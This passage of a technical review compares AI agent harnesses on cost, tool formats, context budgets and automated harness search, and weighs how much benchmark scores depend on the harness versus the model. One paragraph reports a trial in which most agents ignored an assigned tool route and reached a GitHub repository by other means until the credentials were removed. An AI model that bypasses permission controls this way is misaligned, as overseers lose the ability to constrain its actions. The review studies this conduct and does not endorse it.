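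| Model | Household tasks (ALFWorld) | Online shopping (WebShop) | Science tasks (ScienceWorld) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −3.0 | +5.8 | −3.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | −9.7 | −2.7 | +6.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | −36.6 | +4.9 | −4.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.5 | +4.1 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −3.8 | +0.5 | −2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +10.5 | −1.2 | +2.8 |

MCP did better in eight of the 18 comparisons and the command line in ten. Neither format was better overall, but the choice could matter a lot for a particular model and task. The experiment used made-up commands, so the command line lost the advantage of familiarity it has with real programs such as `gh`.

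A fixed format can cause errors. Shi and colleagues also tested a harness in which Gemini 2.5 Flash first chose an action and then expressed it in the required format. If the format was wrong, the model corrected only the format and kept the action. With MCP, this raised its scores by 4.4 to 9.0 points, which suggests that the model had sometimes chosen a suitable action but failed to format it correctly.

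### What a shared format is for

These experiments support Willison's view for a capable coding agent that has a shell and works with well-known services. The case for protocols depends more on connecting systems and checking permissions than on making agents more capable.

Without a shared format, connecting seven harnesses to 40 services could take 7 × 40 = 280 separate integrations. With one, each harness and each service would support the format once, for a total of 47 implementations. Command-line programs offer much the same benefit, since any harness with a shell can run them. MCP therefore adds most where an agent has no shell, as in many chat apps, or where a service has no good command-line program. Alier Forment and colleagues also think a searchable list of tools is worth the overhead for an agent that cannot know in advance which services it will need. An agent built for one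 fixed job, by contrast, would load descriptions of tools it never uses.

Permission checks are easier when every operation has a name. A harness can allow `count_likes` and block `delete_post`, whereas a shell command is free text that may run several programs at once. An MCP server can also leave a tool off the list it sends to callers who are not allowed to use it. Since July 2026, MCP requests sent over the web have carried the tool's name in a header, so a company's gateway can block a call without reading the rest of the message.

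These checks apply only to calls that go through the protocol. In an early trial by Alier Forment and colleagues, agents could use GitHub's MCP server or reach the repository in other ways. Only six of 21 runs used the MCP tools exclusively, and telling the agents which method to use made little difference. Most agents kept to the assigned method only after the researchers removed the login details needed for the other one.

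## The harness: how the parts are run together

Memory stores, skill files and tool servers do nothing on their own. The harness is the program that searches the notes, loads the files and sends the requests on every pass through the agent loop. Harness engineering has only recently been seen as a discipline. *Fragments* reports that nobody at the software retreat's first meeting in early 2026 had heard of it, and that by July it had its own session. Much of the work is choosing what to put in the limited context window. Agents can now write and revise harnesses too, though the improvements sometimes don't carry over to new tasks.

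### Choices at every step

A harness fills the context and runs the loop. It also determines how to recover from a failure and when a run may end, as Pan, Zou and colleagues point out in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026). When the user asks for a counter beside the like button, the harness might fill the context with the note about the reactions table, the skill descriptions and a list of tools. The best mix changes during a task. Zhou and colleagues suggest giving memory more room while the agent plans, and skills more room while it carries out the plan.

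A model that keeps repeating the same steps may never produce the message that ends the agent loop, so harnesses limit the number of steps, the cost, the time and how deeply sub-agents can be nested.

A harness also needs a rule for replies that reach the length limit. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B on 447 coding tasks. Claude Code prompted the model to continue after it reached the limit, and only one of the 52 runs in which this happened ended there. OpenCode, an open-source harness, did not prompt the model to continue. 34 of its runs ended at the limit, and 33 of those failed. Liu and Han then gave OpenCode the same prompt and reran 41 tasks it had failed by stopping early. Its average success was 63.4% with the prompt and 58.5% without, a difference that could easily be chance.

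The harness can also pass work to sub-agents with fresh context windows. In Pan and colleagues' system, a parent agent starts child agents, gives each one only the material it needs, and collects the results.

The harness can check the work before a run ends. Pan and colleagues advise against instructions such as "be careful", because they don't specify an action that an agent can take or an observer can confirm. It is better to require evidence from the target file before the agent can finish. They found that the value of extra modules, such as a separate verifier, depended on how closely they matched the benchmark's criteria for success. For example, a verifier that checks whether code is tidy adds little if the benchmark only runs tests.

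### How the parts feed one another

Zhou and colleagues describe six ways in which memory, skills and protocols supply one another. The examples here are for the coding agent.

| From | To | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Skills | Three records of tests that failed with the database off become the step "start the database" |
| Skills | Memory | Each use of the skill leaves a record of what worked |
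| Skills | Protocols | The step "look up the likes" becomes a call to `count_likes` |
| Protocols | Skills | A stable format for `count_likes` makes it worth writing a skill for weekly reports |
| Memory | Protocols | Records of failed calls to one server lead the harness to try another |
| Protocols | Memory | The harness saves the answer "42 likes" with its date |

These links let an agent build on its own experience, but they can also spread an error. Suppose a test fails because the network drops for a moment, and the model writes the note "The likes tests fail unless caching is off." Later, the harness turns the note into a skill that begins by switching caching off. The tests then pass, as they would have with caching on, but no run checks this, so each success goes into memory as further evidence for the skill.

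Zhou and colleagues argue that quality control in a single part cannot stop such a cascade. In this example, the skill file is well formed, the tool calls are valid and the later records are accurate. Zhou and colleagues base their argument on how the parts connect and do not measure how often such cascades happen. Cascades are also harder to stop because the links run at different speeds. A tool call takes seconds, but a harness may revise its skills only after many sessions.

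A harness could break the circle by running the tests with and without the new step before adding it to the library. It could also link each skill to the records it was based on, so that someone who finds the false note can find the skill too. *Agent Harness for Large Language Model Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that in many systems the model writes its own memories, which makes the harness responsible for checking them. It names only one system, AgentSys, that applies security controls when memories are written.

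### The context budget

Memory, skills and tool descriptions all compete for the context window. They also cost tokens repeatedly, because most harnesses send the history again at every step. Let *P* be the preamble, the fixed text that goes out with every call, and let *h* be the number of tokens each step adds. Call number *k* then contains *P* + (*k* − 1)*h* tokens, and the total over *N* steps is:

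total input = *N* × *P* + *h* × *N*(*N* − 1)/2

The preamble's contribution grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the history's grows roughly with the square of that number. In long runs, the number of steps can therefore matter more than the size of the preamble.

Liu and Han measured preambles of about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code and 800 in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line. On 45 hard coding tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Claude Code took an average of 104 steps and mini-SWE-agent 141. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the totals are:

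| Harness | All preambles | All history | Total input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 104 × 16,600 = 1.7 million | 1,000 × 5,356 = 5.4 million | 7.1 million |
| mini-SWE-agent | 141 × 800 = 0.1 million | 1,000 × 9,870 = 9.9 million | 10.0 million |

The harness with the much smaller preamble uses about 40% more tokens. It would have used fewer only if it had finished within 118 steps. Actual growth per step was typically 1,308 tokens in Claude Code and 1,037 in mini-SWE-agent, which would give totals of 8.7 million and 10.3 million tokens. Using the average number of steps in the formula also understates the average total, because unusually long runs add so many tokens.

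These extra tokens cost very little, because DeepSeek charged about 3% of its full price for text it had already processed, which was nearly all of the input. A task cost 1.02 yuan with mini-SWE-agent and 0.98 yuan with Claude Code.

The order can also reverse with another model. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the two harnesses took similar numbers of steps, 88 in Claude Code and 80 in mini-SWE-agent. But Claude Code sent about 75,000 tokens per step and mini-SWE-agent 46,000, for totals of 6.6 million and 3.7 million tokens per task. Claude Code had a larger preamble and also kept much more of the model's own text in the history.

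The formula also shows that loading text late saves tokens. A 500-token note in the preamble of a 104-step run uses 52,000 tokens in total. If the model fetches the note at step 90, only the remaining 14 calls include it, and the total falls to 7,000.

Many harnesses compact a long history, replacing it with a summary. In the 141-step example, a 5,000-token summary after step 70 would reduce the total from 10.0 to about 5.4 million tokens, not counting the call that writes it. Sub-agents save tokens in a similar way. A single run of 100 steps sends 4.95 million tokens of history, while four sub-agents with 25 steps each send 1.2 million in total. The saving is smaller in practice because the sub-agents need instructions and may have to reread the same files.

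Compaction also keeps a run from overflowing the context window. Mini-SWE-agent does not compact, and 11 of its 45 runs with Qwen3.8-27B on the hard tasks ended when the history exceeded the model's window of 131,000 tokens. Claude Code and OpenCode, which do compact, lost at most one run each this way. But they solved only three of the 11 tasks between them, so most of those runs would probably have failed even with compaction.

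### How well models use long inputs

Context rot affects even models built for long inputs, according to *Agent Harness for Large Language Model Agents*.

Adding material to the prompt can lower accuracy well before the context window is full. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-120b classify texts with different numbers of solved examples in the prompt. On seven of nine datasets, accuracy was lower with all the available examples than with 32. The average fell from 69.6% to 68.2%, although the examples took up only about 7,400 tokens. On three other datasets, using all the examples raised the average from 35.4% to 40.8%. Two of these had about 200 categories each, so 32 examples could not cover them all.

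Long histories of an agent's own work may do less harm. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code sent more than twice as many tokens per step as OpenCode, yet it solved at least as many of the hard tasks. The harnesses also differ in other ways, so this is not a clean test of input length. Context management seems to matter more when the window is small. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which context management nearly doubled a small model's score with a 20,000-token window.

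### Propose, test and keep

Developers usually improve a harness by reading records of failed runs, changing something and trying again. Several research groups have automated this. They keep the model's weights fixed and search for the harness with the highest average score on a set of tasks.

In *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build*, Seong, Yin and colleagues (2026) write out the loop as an algorithm with three agents. A worker attempts the task. An evaluator compares the result with a checklist, diagnoses any failure and gives a score. If the score is the highest so far, the program keeps that version of the harness as the best. An evolution agent then reads the history of all attempts and edits the best version, and the loop starts again. The paper reports no experimental results.

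The loop works especially well when the test is exact. Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026), in *AutoHarness*, started from a chess competition in which 78% of the losses by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came from illegal moves. They had the same model write two functions for each of 145 text games, one to propose moves and one to check whether a move is legal. The game engine reported illegal moves, and the model used up to five of these errors at a time to correct the code. It revised both functions if the checker had approved an illegal move, but only the move-proposing function if the checker had rightly rejected it. The search mostly refined promising versions of the code but sometimes returned to others.

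The search took 14.5 rounds on average, and the finished programs allowed no illegal moves in new test games. During play, the harness rejected any illegal move and prompted the model for another. In 16 two-player games, Gemini 2.5 Flash with its harness won 56.3% of matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 38.2%.

Lou and colleagues also had the model write a program for each of 16 one-player games that chose every move without calling a model. The programs earned an average reward of 0.870, compared with 0.844 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting, and cost almost nothing to run. But each program works for only one game, and most real tasks have no engine that reliably reports every mistake.

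Lee and colleagues' Meta-Harness searches for complete harnesses. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, proposes new versions as Python programs. Every version's code, scores and full run records go into a folder that Claude Code searches with ordinary file tools. In the most demanding case, Claude Code read a median of 82 files per round. A typical search tests about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds and takes a few hours.

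The search worked much better when Claude Code could read the full records. In the text-sorting experiment, the median harness reached 50.0% accuracy on the search tasks with the full records, compared with 34.6% with only the earlier code and scores. Adding summaries to the code and scores raised the median only to 34.9%. In another search, two early versions combined the same rewritten prompt with changes to the program's structure, and both did worse than the starting point. After comparing the records, Claude Code identified the prompt as the likely cause and tested the structural changes separately.

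The best harness for classifying text scored 48.6% on test questions, 7.7 points more than the best human-designed harness, while adding less than a quarter as many tokens to the context. Its lead was 2.9 points on nine datasets not used in the search.

For mathematics, Lee and colleagues searched for a better way to retrieve solved problems as examples. The resulting harness raised accuracy on 200 new olympiad-level problems by an average of 4.7 points across five models, four of which the search had not used. BM25 keyword search was only 1.3 points behind, so most of the gain came from retrieving examples at all, not from the improved retrieval method.

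In *Self-Harness* (2026), the agent revises its own harness. It looks for patterns in its failed runs, proposes small edits and keeps those that pass regression tests, which check that what worked before still works. Three models improved on all three benchmarks, including on tasks whose records the agent never received. However, scores on those tasks helped determine which edits to keep, so they were not a fully independent test. The agents also started from a minimal harness, which left a lot of room for improvement.

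### Fitting the test

A search for a better harness can select one that suits the particular test tasks, or one that scored well on them by luck. Suppose 20 harnesses all have a true pass rate of 60%, and each attempts 100 tasks once. If the results vary independently, the standard deviation of each harness's score is 4.9 points, and the best of the 20 will score about 69% on average. The apparent nine-point gain would be due entirely to chance.

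Lee and colleagues took this risk with Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks. They used the same tasks for the search and the final score because they considered the benchmark too small to split. With Claude Opus 4.6, their harness scored 76.4%, compared with 74.7% for one of the hand-built harnesses it started from, a difference of one or two tasks. They checked the code for answers to specific tasks, but that does not rule out luck. The scores are also out of date. *Scaling Trajectories for Complex Tasks through Recursive Self-Rewrite* (2026) cites a system called StateM, with a reported 95.3% on version 2.1 of the benchmark, and the release of version 4.0.

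*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) split Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 tasks for finding better harnesses, 10 for choosing the best one and 34 for the final test. On the final tasks, the chosen harness changed the score by +1.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, 0 with GPT-5.4 and −1.4 with GPT-5.4 mini. In earlier experiments in the same study, which used the same tasks for search and testing, there were clear gains. The final results show no sign of a real gain on unseen tasks, though 34 tasks are too few to rule out one of several points.

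*HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) found a similar problem on a larger scale. In 115 of 162 searches, the final harness's score on the test tasks was lower than the best score during the search. Luck and overfitting may not explain the whole difference, because the test tasks may have been harder in some cases.

Searching for a better harness also gives an agent many attempts at the same tasks, which can raise its score even if the design doesn't improve. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) cites a finding that, with the same computing budget, searching for a harness does not reliably beat running the original agent several times or having it refine its answers.

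Newer studies separate the tasks more strictly. *HarnessFlow* (2026) chooses a harness on one set of tasks and reports its score on another. *HarnessCompass* (2026) searches with 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and tests on the other 450. *VERSE* (2026) uses 110 tasks to improve the harness, 50 to choose a version and 108 to test it. It also tests on 107 tasks that came out months later. The agent that edits the harness never sees the 50 tasks used to choose a version, but it gets a short summary of the results on them, including whether each apparent gain held up in a rerun.

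Some improvements carry over to other tasks. *MemoHarness* (2026) searched for harnesses on one benchmark, then tested them on six others and found some gains there too. *SoL-Pi* (2026), which searches for harnesses that use fewer tokens, reports preliminary evidence that its changes work beyond the tasks used to develop them. Zhou and colleagues warn that a harness which revises itself without enough oversight may add new faults faster than it fixes old ones.

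### Harnesses in plain language

The harnesses in most of these searches are programs, which can be hard for people to read and compare. Pan and colleagues instead write a harness's policy as an ordinary document. It sets out the stages of a task, what to save, when to check the work and when to stop. A general-purpose agent follows the document, while code still runs the tests, tools and other operations that must be exact.

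For one coding harness, a document of 2,900 tokens replaced 60,100 tokens of code and related files. The real reduction is smaller, because the code also contained machinery that the new system supplies separately. But a developer can remove the document's paragraph about verification, for example, and measure the effect without searching through 68 files.

Pan and colleagues also converted the harness that Meta-Harness had found for Terminal-Bench 2 with Claude Opus 4.6. With GPT-5.4 mini, the original code solved 36.0% of the tasks and the plain-language version solved 53.9%. The code may have been fitted too closely to the earlier model, or it may not have worked properly in the new set-up.

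On the coding tasks, following the plain-language documents used about 2.2 million input tokens per task, compared with 284,000 for the original code. Pan and colleagues also got scores 1.6 to 4 points higher on all three benchmarks when they gave the same text to Codex as an ordinary prompt instead of using the special system for carrying out the documents.

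## How much of an agent's ability comes from the harness

A model without a harness would solve none of the tasks in a coding benchmark, so researchers keep the model fixed and compare harnesses. The gap between harnesses is more than 20 points in some comparisons, but in others it is no larger than the difference between two runs of the same agent. Most of the largest gaps involve very small models or a harness that fails with a particular model, though a fuller harness also helps strong models with some open-ended tasks.

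### Model, harness, interaction and noise

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, write a benchmark score as a sum:

score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + noise

The model effect is how far a model's average over all harnesses is above or below the overall average. The harness effect is how far a harness's average over all models is above or below that overall average. The interaction is how much better or worse a particular model-harness pair does than these two effects predict. Noise is how far a single run departs from the pair's average.

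Liu and Han ran several models twice in each harness on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The table shows the average number of tasks solved for two models and two harnesses.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 20.5 | 27 | 23.75 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 14 | 11 | 12.5 |
| Average | 17.25 | 19 | 18.125 |

The model effect is 23.75 − 18.125, or about 5.6 tasks, for DeepSeek and against Qwen. The harness effect is 19 − 18.125, or about 0.9 tasks, for OpenCode. If the two effects simply added, DeepSeek in OpenCode would solve 18.125 + 5.625 + 0.875 = 24.625 tasks. It solved 27, so the interaction is about 2.4 tasks. Two runs of the same model and harness differed by at most two tasks.

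DeepSeek solved 6.5 more tasks with OpenCode than with mini-SWE-agent, while Qwen solved three fewer. The average gain of 1.75 tasks poorly predicts the result for either model. These four model-harness pairs are a clear example because the harness's effect depends unusually strongly on the model. Across all seven models that Liu and Han tested, the two harnesses were 1.1 points apart on average. Even with DeepSeek, they were less than two points apart on 445 easier tasks.

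Researchers measure each effect over many pairs by squaring the deviations and adding them up. Wang and colleagues did this for five open-weight models in five harnesses, with three runs of 107 medical tasks. The harness effect and the interaction together accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. The same calculation for the four pairs above gives 17%.

No single percentage of an agent's ability comes from its harness, because the share depends heavily on which models are compared. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested five models in four harnesses on 63 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. Their results imply that the choice of model accounts for 88% of the variation, leaving 12% for the harness, the interaction between model and harness, and noise. With only the two strongest models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, the model's share falls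 to 42%. The harness looks decisive when the models are similar, and adding a weak model reduces its apparent importance.

### Large gaps between harnesses

*SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls harness design "a primary determinant of agent performance". It cites an experiment in which the software company LangChain raised its agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 52.8% to 66.5% by changing only the harness. Those two figures don't show how much the score varies between runs, or whether the new harness would do as well on other tasks.

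Li and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the harness can matter even for leading models. The table shows how many of the 63 tasks each model solved.

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 |
| Pi | 19 | 38 |

Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could be chance, since each task was scored only once. Its drop from 36 tasks in OpenHands to 19 in Pi, a net loss of 17, is much harder to explain by chance. In Liu and Han's tests, a rerun typically changed 13% of outcomes, which would be about eight of 63 tasks, and the changes mostly cancelled out.

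Records of the runs show how a harness can suit one model and not another. Pi's shell has no default time limit, and 34 runs on two benchmarks got stuck on a command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limit on most commands. OpenHands ends a run when the model repeats a failing action. It ended 55 runs this way, 48 of them because Kimi K3 kept leaving a required input out of an edit request. Kimi did best in openJiuwen on all three of the study's benchmarks, by 5.6 to 11.1 points.

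A similar mismatch produced a large gap in *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general work tasks and gave partial credit for unfinished work. The best and worst harnesses were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart for nine of the models, but 39.2 points apart for Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen did worst in Goose, which has no separate tool for reading text files. It kept requesting one anyway, while other models read the files through the shell. Without Goose and Nanobot, its two worst harnesses, Qwen's gap would be 6.8 points.

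Liu and Han cite a 23.8-point spread between six harnesses in Harness-Bench, apparently from an earlier version. In the current version, the seven harnesses' average scores across all models and tasks differ by only 6.6 points.

In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) ran seven harnesses with three models on 350 coding tasks, three times each. The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring harnesses was 24.3 points with Qwen 3.6-flash (Liu and Han quote 27.4, again apparently from an earlier version) and about 10 with each of the other two models. GenericAgent scored lowest with all three models but was also very cheap. With GLM 5.1, it cost $86 for all the tasks, compared with $389 for Hermes Agent, the highest-scoring harness. Without GenericAgent and a harness derived from it, the gaps shrink to between 4.4 and 10.3 points.

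Claw-SWE-Bench also shows how much a score can depend on the adapter, the code that connects a harness to the benchmark. With a minimal adapter, the model had to write its changes as a patch, a text format in which one wrong line number can make the whole file unusable. The benchmark could not apply 69% of these patches, and OpenClaw solved 19.3% of the tasks. With a full adapter, the model edited the files directly and the benchmark worked out the changes. The same model and harness then solved 71.2%. Zheng and colleagues used full adapters in the main comparison, but a less suitable adapter could still lower a harness's score.

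The gaps also appear outside coding. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) reports that the same model's score varied by up to 28 points. In Starace's statistical analysis, one harness raised the reference model's success (a coefficient of +1.29) but lowered that of Anthropic's small model Haiku (1.29 − 2.13 = −0.84). On a different subset of the data, the benefit for the reference model almost disappeared (+0.08).

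The harness makes the biggest difference for small models running on ordinary computers. Wang and Huang built Mingbird, a harness for models with one to nine billion weights, and compared it with three other harnesses on 18 tasks. The table shows average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Harness | 2 billion weights | 4 billion | 12 billion | 35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mingbird | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
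| Goose | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| OpenCode | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| agent-mini | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.09 |

In Mingbird, the smallest model scored almost as well as models many times its size. In the other harnesses, it usually quit early, with 53 of its 54 runs ending within two minutes although each had at least 90. The comparison favours Mingbird in some ways, because Wang and Huang wrote both the tasks and the harness, and OpenCode and Goose are mainly for large models. Agent-mini scored low with the largest model because the connection between them was faulty.

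Part of Mingbird's advantage comes from checking the files when the model reports that it has finished, and sending it back to work if something is missing. In a separate experiment, Wang and Huang switched off most of these interventions and ran 18 new tasks three times each. The average score fell from 0.86 to 0.71. When every harness's prompt included an instruction to check the work, Mingbird still scored higher than the others. The control has to be in the software because a very small model often fails to follow such an instruction.

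### When changing the harness changes little

Liu and Han compared the harnesses Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode with seven models, and repeated many runs to measure how much scores vary between identical runs. They counted the tasks that changed from solved to unsolved or the reverse. On the 45 hard tasks, a rerun typically changed 13% of outcomes. Swapping the harness also changed 13%, while swapping the model changed 26%.

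The agent also edited similar files when the harness changed. Liu and Han compared the sets of files edited in two runs, using a measure that is 1 when the sets are identical. It averaged 0.80 for reruns, 0.79 after a change of harness and 0.74 after a change of model. No harness was clearly better at particular tasks either. In 12 cases, two harnesses got different results on the same task in both rounds of testing. The same harness did better both times in five of those cases, and the order reversed in the other seven.

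Two harnesses can differ in quality even if swapping them changes as many task results as rerunning one of them. Changes in a rerun tend to cancel out, but changes after a swap add up to a real difference if they mostly go in one direction. Forty-five tasks are also too few to settle the matter for one model, because a test of that size would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time.

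The larger set of 445 tasks gives tighter limits on the difference between harnesses. Liu and Han compared three pairs of harnesses on each of four models, and in eight of the 12 comparisons they could rule out a difference of more than five points. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent were 0.2 points apart, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. This is strong evidence that a large commercial harness and a minimal one can perform equally well on ordinary bug fixes.

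Their results also show that a single run can mislead. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's first run on the larger set, its scores in the three harnesses were at most 0.2 points apart. In the second run, it scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

Liu and Han report similar findings from two other studies. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), the gap between the best and worst of five harnesses with the same model was 4.9 points, while the gap between the best and worst of 12 models in the same harness was 16.8. This comparison slightly exaggerates the model's importance, because the gap tends to grow with the number of systems. If scores follow a normal distribution, the gap for 12 systems should be about 1.4 times the gap for five. Even with that correction, models varied about two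 and a half times as much as harnesses. Most of the results come from single runs, so noise accounts for part of both gaps.

In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested 35 consecutive releases of one harness with a fixed model. The score did not improve significantly, while token use nearly doubled. Liu and Han also found similar scores when they ran Claude Opus 5 in two versions of Claude Code. It solved 34 of the 45 hard tasks in a version from September 2025, and 35 or 36 in three runs of a version one year newer.

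These two experiments bear on Zhou and colleagues' claim that much of the recent progress in agents comes from harnesses. For fixing software bugs, a year of work on Claude Code added little or nothing to the pass rate with a strong model. Better models must therefore account for most of the recent progress on such tasks. But Claude Code was already a mature product in 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the gains from the first agent loops in 2022 and 2023. Pass rates also don't measure some improvements, such as permission checks.

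### A simple and a full harness with ten models

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, tested whether a fuller harness helps weak and strong models equally. They compared mini-SWE-agent with OpenCode, using five Qwen models and five DeepSeek models on three benchmarks:

- SWE-bench Pro, where agents fix reported problems in existing software (300 tasks)
- ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program from scratch to match a working copy that they can run but not read (70 tasks)
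- GitTaskBench, where agents use existing code repositories to complete varied practical tasks (54 tasks)

On SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's advantage over mini-SWE-agent was generally smaller with stronger models. Among the Qwen models, it fell from about 6 points for the weakest to 2.7 for the strongest. The trend was less regular among the DeepSeek models. OpenCode hardly helped the weakest, DeepSeek-R1, and helped the middle ones more. With the strongest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, OpenCode scored 34.3% and mini-SWE-agent 33.7%.

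The narrowing for Qwen could be chance, and Hu and colleagues report no reruns. If two runs disagree on 14% of tasks, the average in Liu and Han's harness swaps, the standard error of each gap is √(0.14 / 300), or about 2.2 points. The standard error of the change in the gap is then about 3.1 points, almost as large as the change.

On the two more open-ended benchmarks, the strongest models benefited most from OpenCode. Only the newest models, such as Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, consistently did better with it on ProgramBench. On GitTaskBench, the benefit began with Qwen3.6-Max in one family and DeepSeek-V3.1 in the other. Hu and colleagues suggest that bug fixing follows a fairly fixed routine, which newer models may have learned in training. Rebuilding a program can require tens of thousands of lines of code, so extra tools are more useful, but the model must manage them well.

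To find out which parts of a harness help, Hu and colleagues added components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time and ran all 200 ProgramBench tasks. The table shows the change in score compared with mini-SWE-agent alone, which scored 42.9 with Qwen3.7-Max and 45.1 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Change to the harness | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Add tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files | +4.6 | +3.5 |
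| Add sub-agents designed for this type of task | +5.9 | +4.5 |
| Add context compression | −4.9 | −3.9 |
| Add all the components | +7.4 | +6.2 |
| Use OpenCode instead | +8.8 | +7.3 |
| Use Claude Code instead | +9.5 | +7.6 |

A planning tool helped both models slightly. Skills loaded on demand also helped, especially with DeepSeek. General sub-agents for jobs such as design and testing made the results worse, even though the agents used many more tools. The useful sub-agents had narrower jobs: studying the original program's behaviour, comparing it with the copy, and reviewing the final result. Their gains may not carry over to tasks without a working original to compare against.

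Context compression replaced long tool outputs with short previews and summarised older messages. It cut input tokens by 54% with Qwen and 77% with DeepSeek, but the agents also stopped much sooner. DeepSeek averaged 54 steps instead of 142. Hu and colleagues attribute this to compression removing requirements and details that the agent needed later.

The full set of components made the agent's investigation of the original program more balanced, not simply longer. While rebuilding jq, a data-processing tool, mini-SWE-agent ran the original 133 times and passed 25% of the tests. With all the components, the agent ran it 43 times and passed 68%. For calcurse, a calendar program, trial runs rose from three to 45 and the share of tests passed from 62% to 75%.

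The complete set included the two components that did harm by themselves, so a version without them might do even better. Hu and colleagues did not test that combination.

They also ran every model with reasoning switched off, which may have exaggerated the value of a fuller harness. When Liu and Han switched off reasoning in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its successes in mini-SWE-agent fell from 28 to 18 out of 90 attempts, while its results in Claude Code and OpenCode hardly changed.

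### Whether a good harness can replace a good model

A harness and a model are substitutes if a better harness helps weak models more than strong ones, and complements if it helps strong models more. Results that Hu and colleagues collected from the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard illustrate substitution. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
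| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8 | 66.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9 | 70.4 |

Changing only the harness gained 13.6 points, and changing only the model gained 12.1. Changing both gained 17.6 points, less than the 25.7-point sum of the separate gains, because the newer model could already do some of what OpenHands had helped the older one to do. Liu and Han's four pairs show the opposite pattern, as OpenCode gained 6.5 tasks with the stronger model and lost three with the weaker one.

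Other comparisons also disagree on whether stronger models are less sensitive to the harness. In Harness-Bench, the scores of models with higher averages varied less between harnesses. But in *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long office-style tasks in several languages, the score of the leading model, Claude Opus 4.8, varied by 22.5 points across four harnesses, while GLM-5.1's varied by less than one point.

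Part of the explanation may be that harness components do different jobs. Mingbird's completion checks make up for tiny models' failure to check their own work, so a model that already does this gains little from them. Sub-agents give a model more options, which a weak model may use badly. A harness can contain both kinds of component, so it may act partly as a substitute for the model's own ability and partly as a complement to it.

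Either pattern can also appear because scores cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved only two to six of the 63 tasks in Li and colleagues' test, so its results had little room to vary between harnesses. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93% to 95% of Liu and Han's larger task set in every harness. Differences are easiest to find when a model solves around half the tasks. A strong model may therefore seem to need its harness less on an easy benchmark and more on a hard one, even if the harness helps it equally on both.

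### Why the studies disagree

The type of task explains some of the disagreement. Liu and Han mostly tested bug fixes in well-known software projects, where a shell and a capable model are often enough. They also tested spreadsheet editing and data analysis, but with only one model. Hu and colleagues found gains of around 7 to 9 points when strong models used a commercial-style harness to build whole programs.

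The amount of text also matters, because context management helps when a model would otherwise run out of room but can do harm when there is room to spare. In an experiment by Lewis (2026) that Liu and Han cite, context management nearly doubled the score of a small model with room for just 20,000 tokens. In Hu and colleagues' ProgramBench runs with mini-SWE-agent, the average prompt was only about 38,000 tokens with Qwen and 71,000 with DeepSeek. They had set the compression budget at 350,000 tokens, so much of the text that compression removed would probably have fitted.

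Many large gaps between harnesses also come from agents that never deliver a result. Wang and colleagues found that two harnesses usually differed more in how often they produced an answer than in their scores on the questions both answered. An unusable patch, a stuck command or a missing file-reading tool can make an agent fail a task the model could have solved. These failures are real effects of a harness or its adapter, but fixing one bug may remove most of the gap. They don't show that a more elaborate harness would improve an agent that already works.

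Without repeated runs, small differences look more meaningful than they are. Liu and Han cite a study that ran each agent ten times on SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and scores still varied when the researchers set the model's sampling temperature to zero. Harness-Bench ran each combination once, so some of its gaps of 5.0 to 9.5 points are probably due to chance, especially because each gap compares the best and worst of seven harnesses, which favours extreme results.

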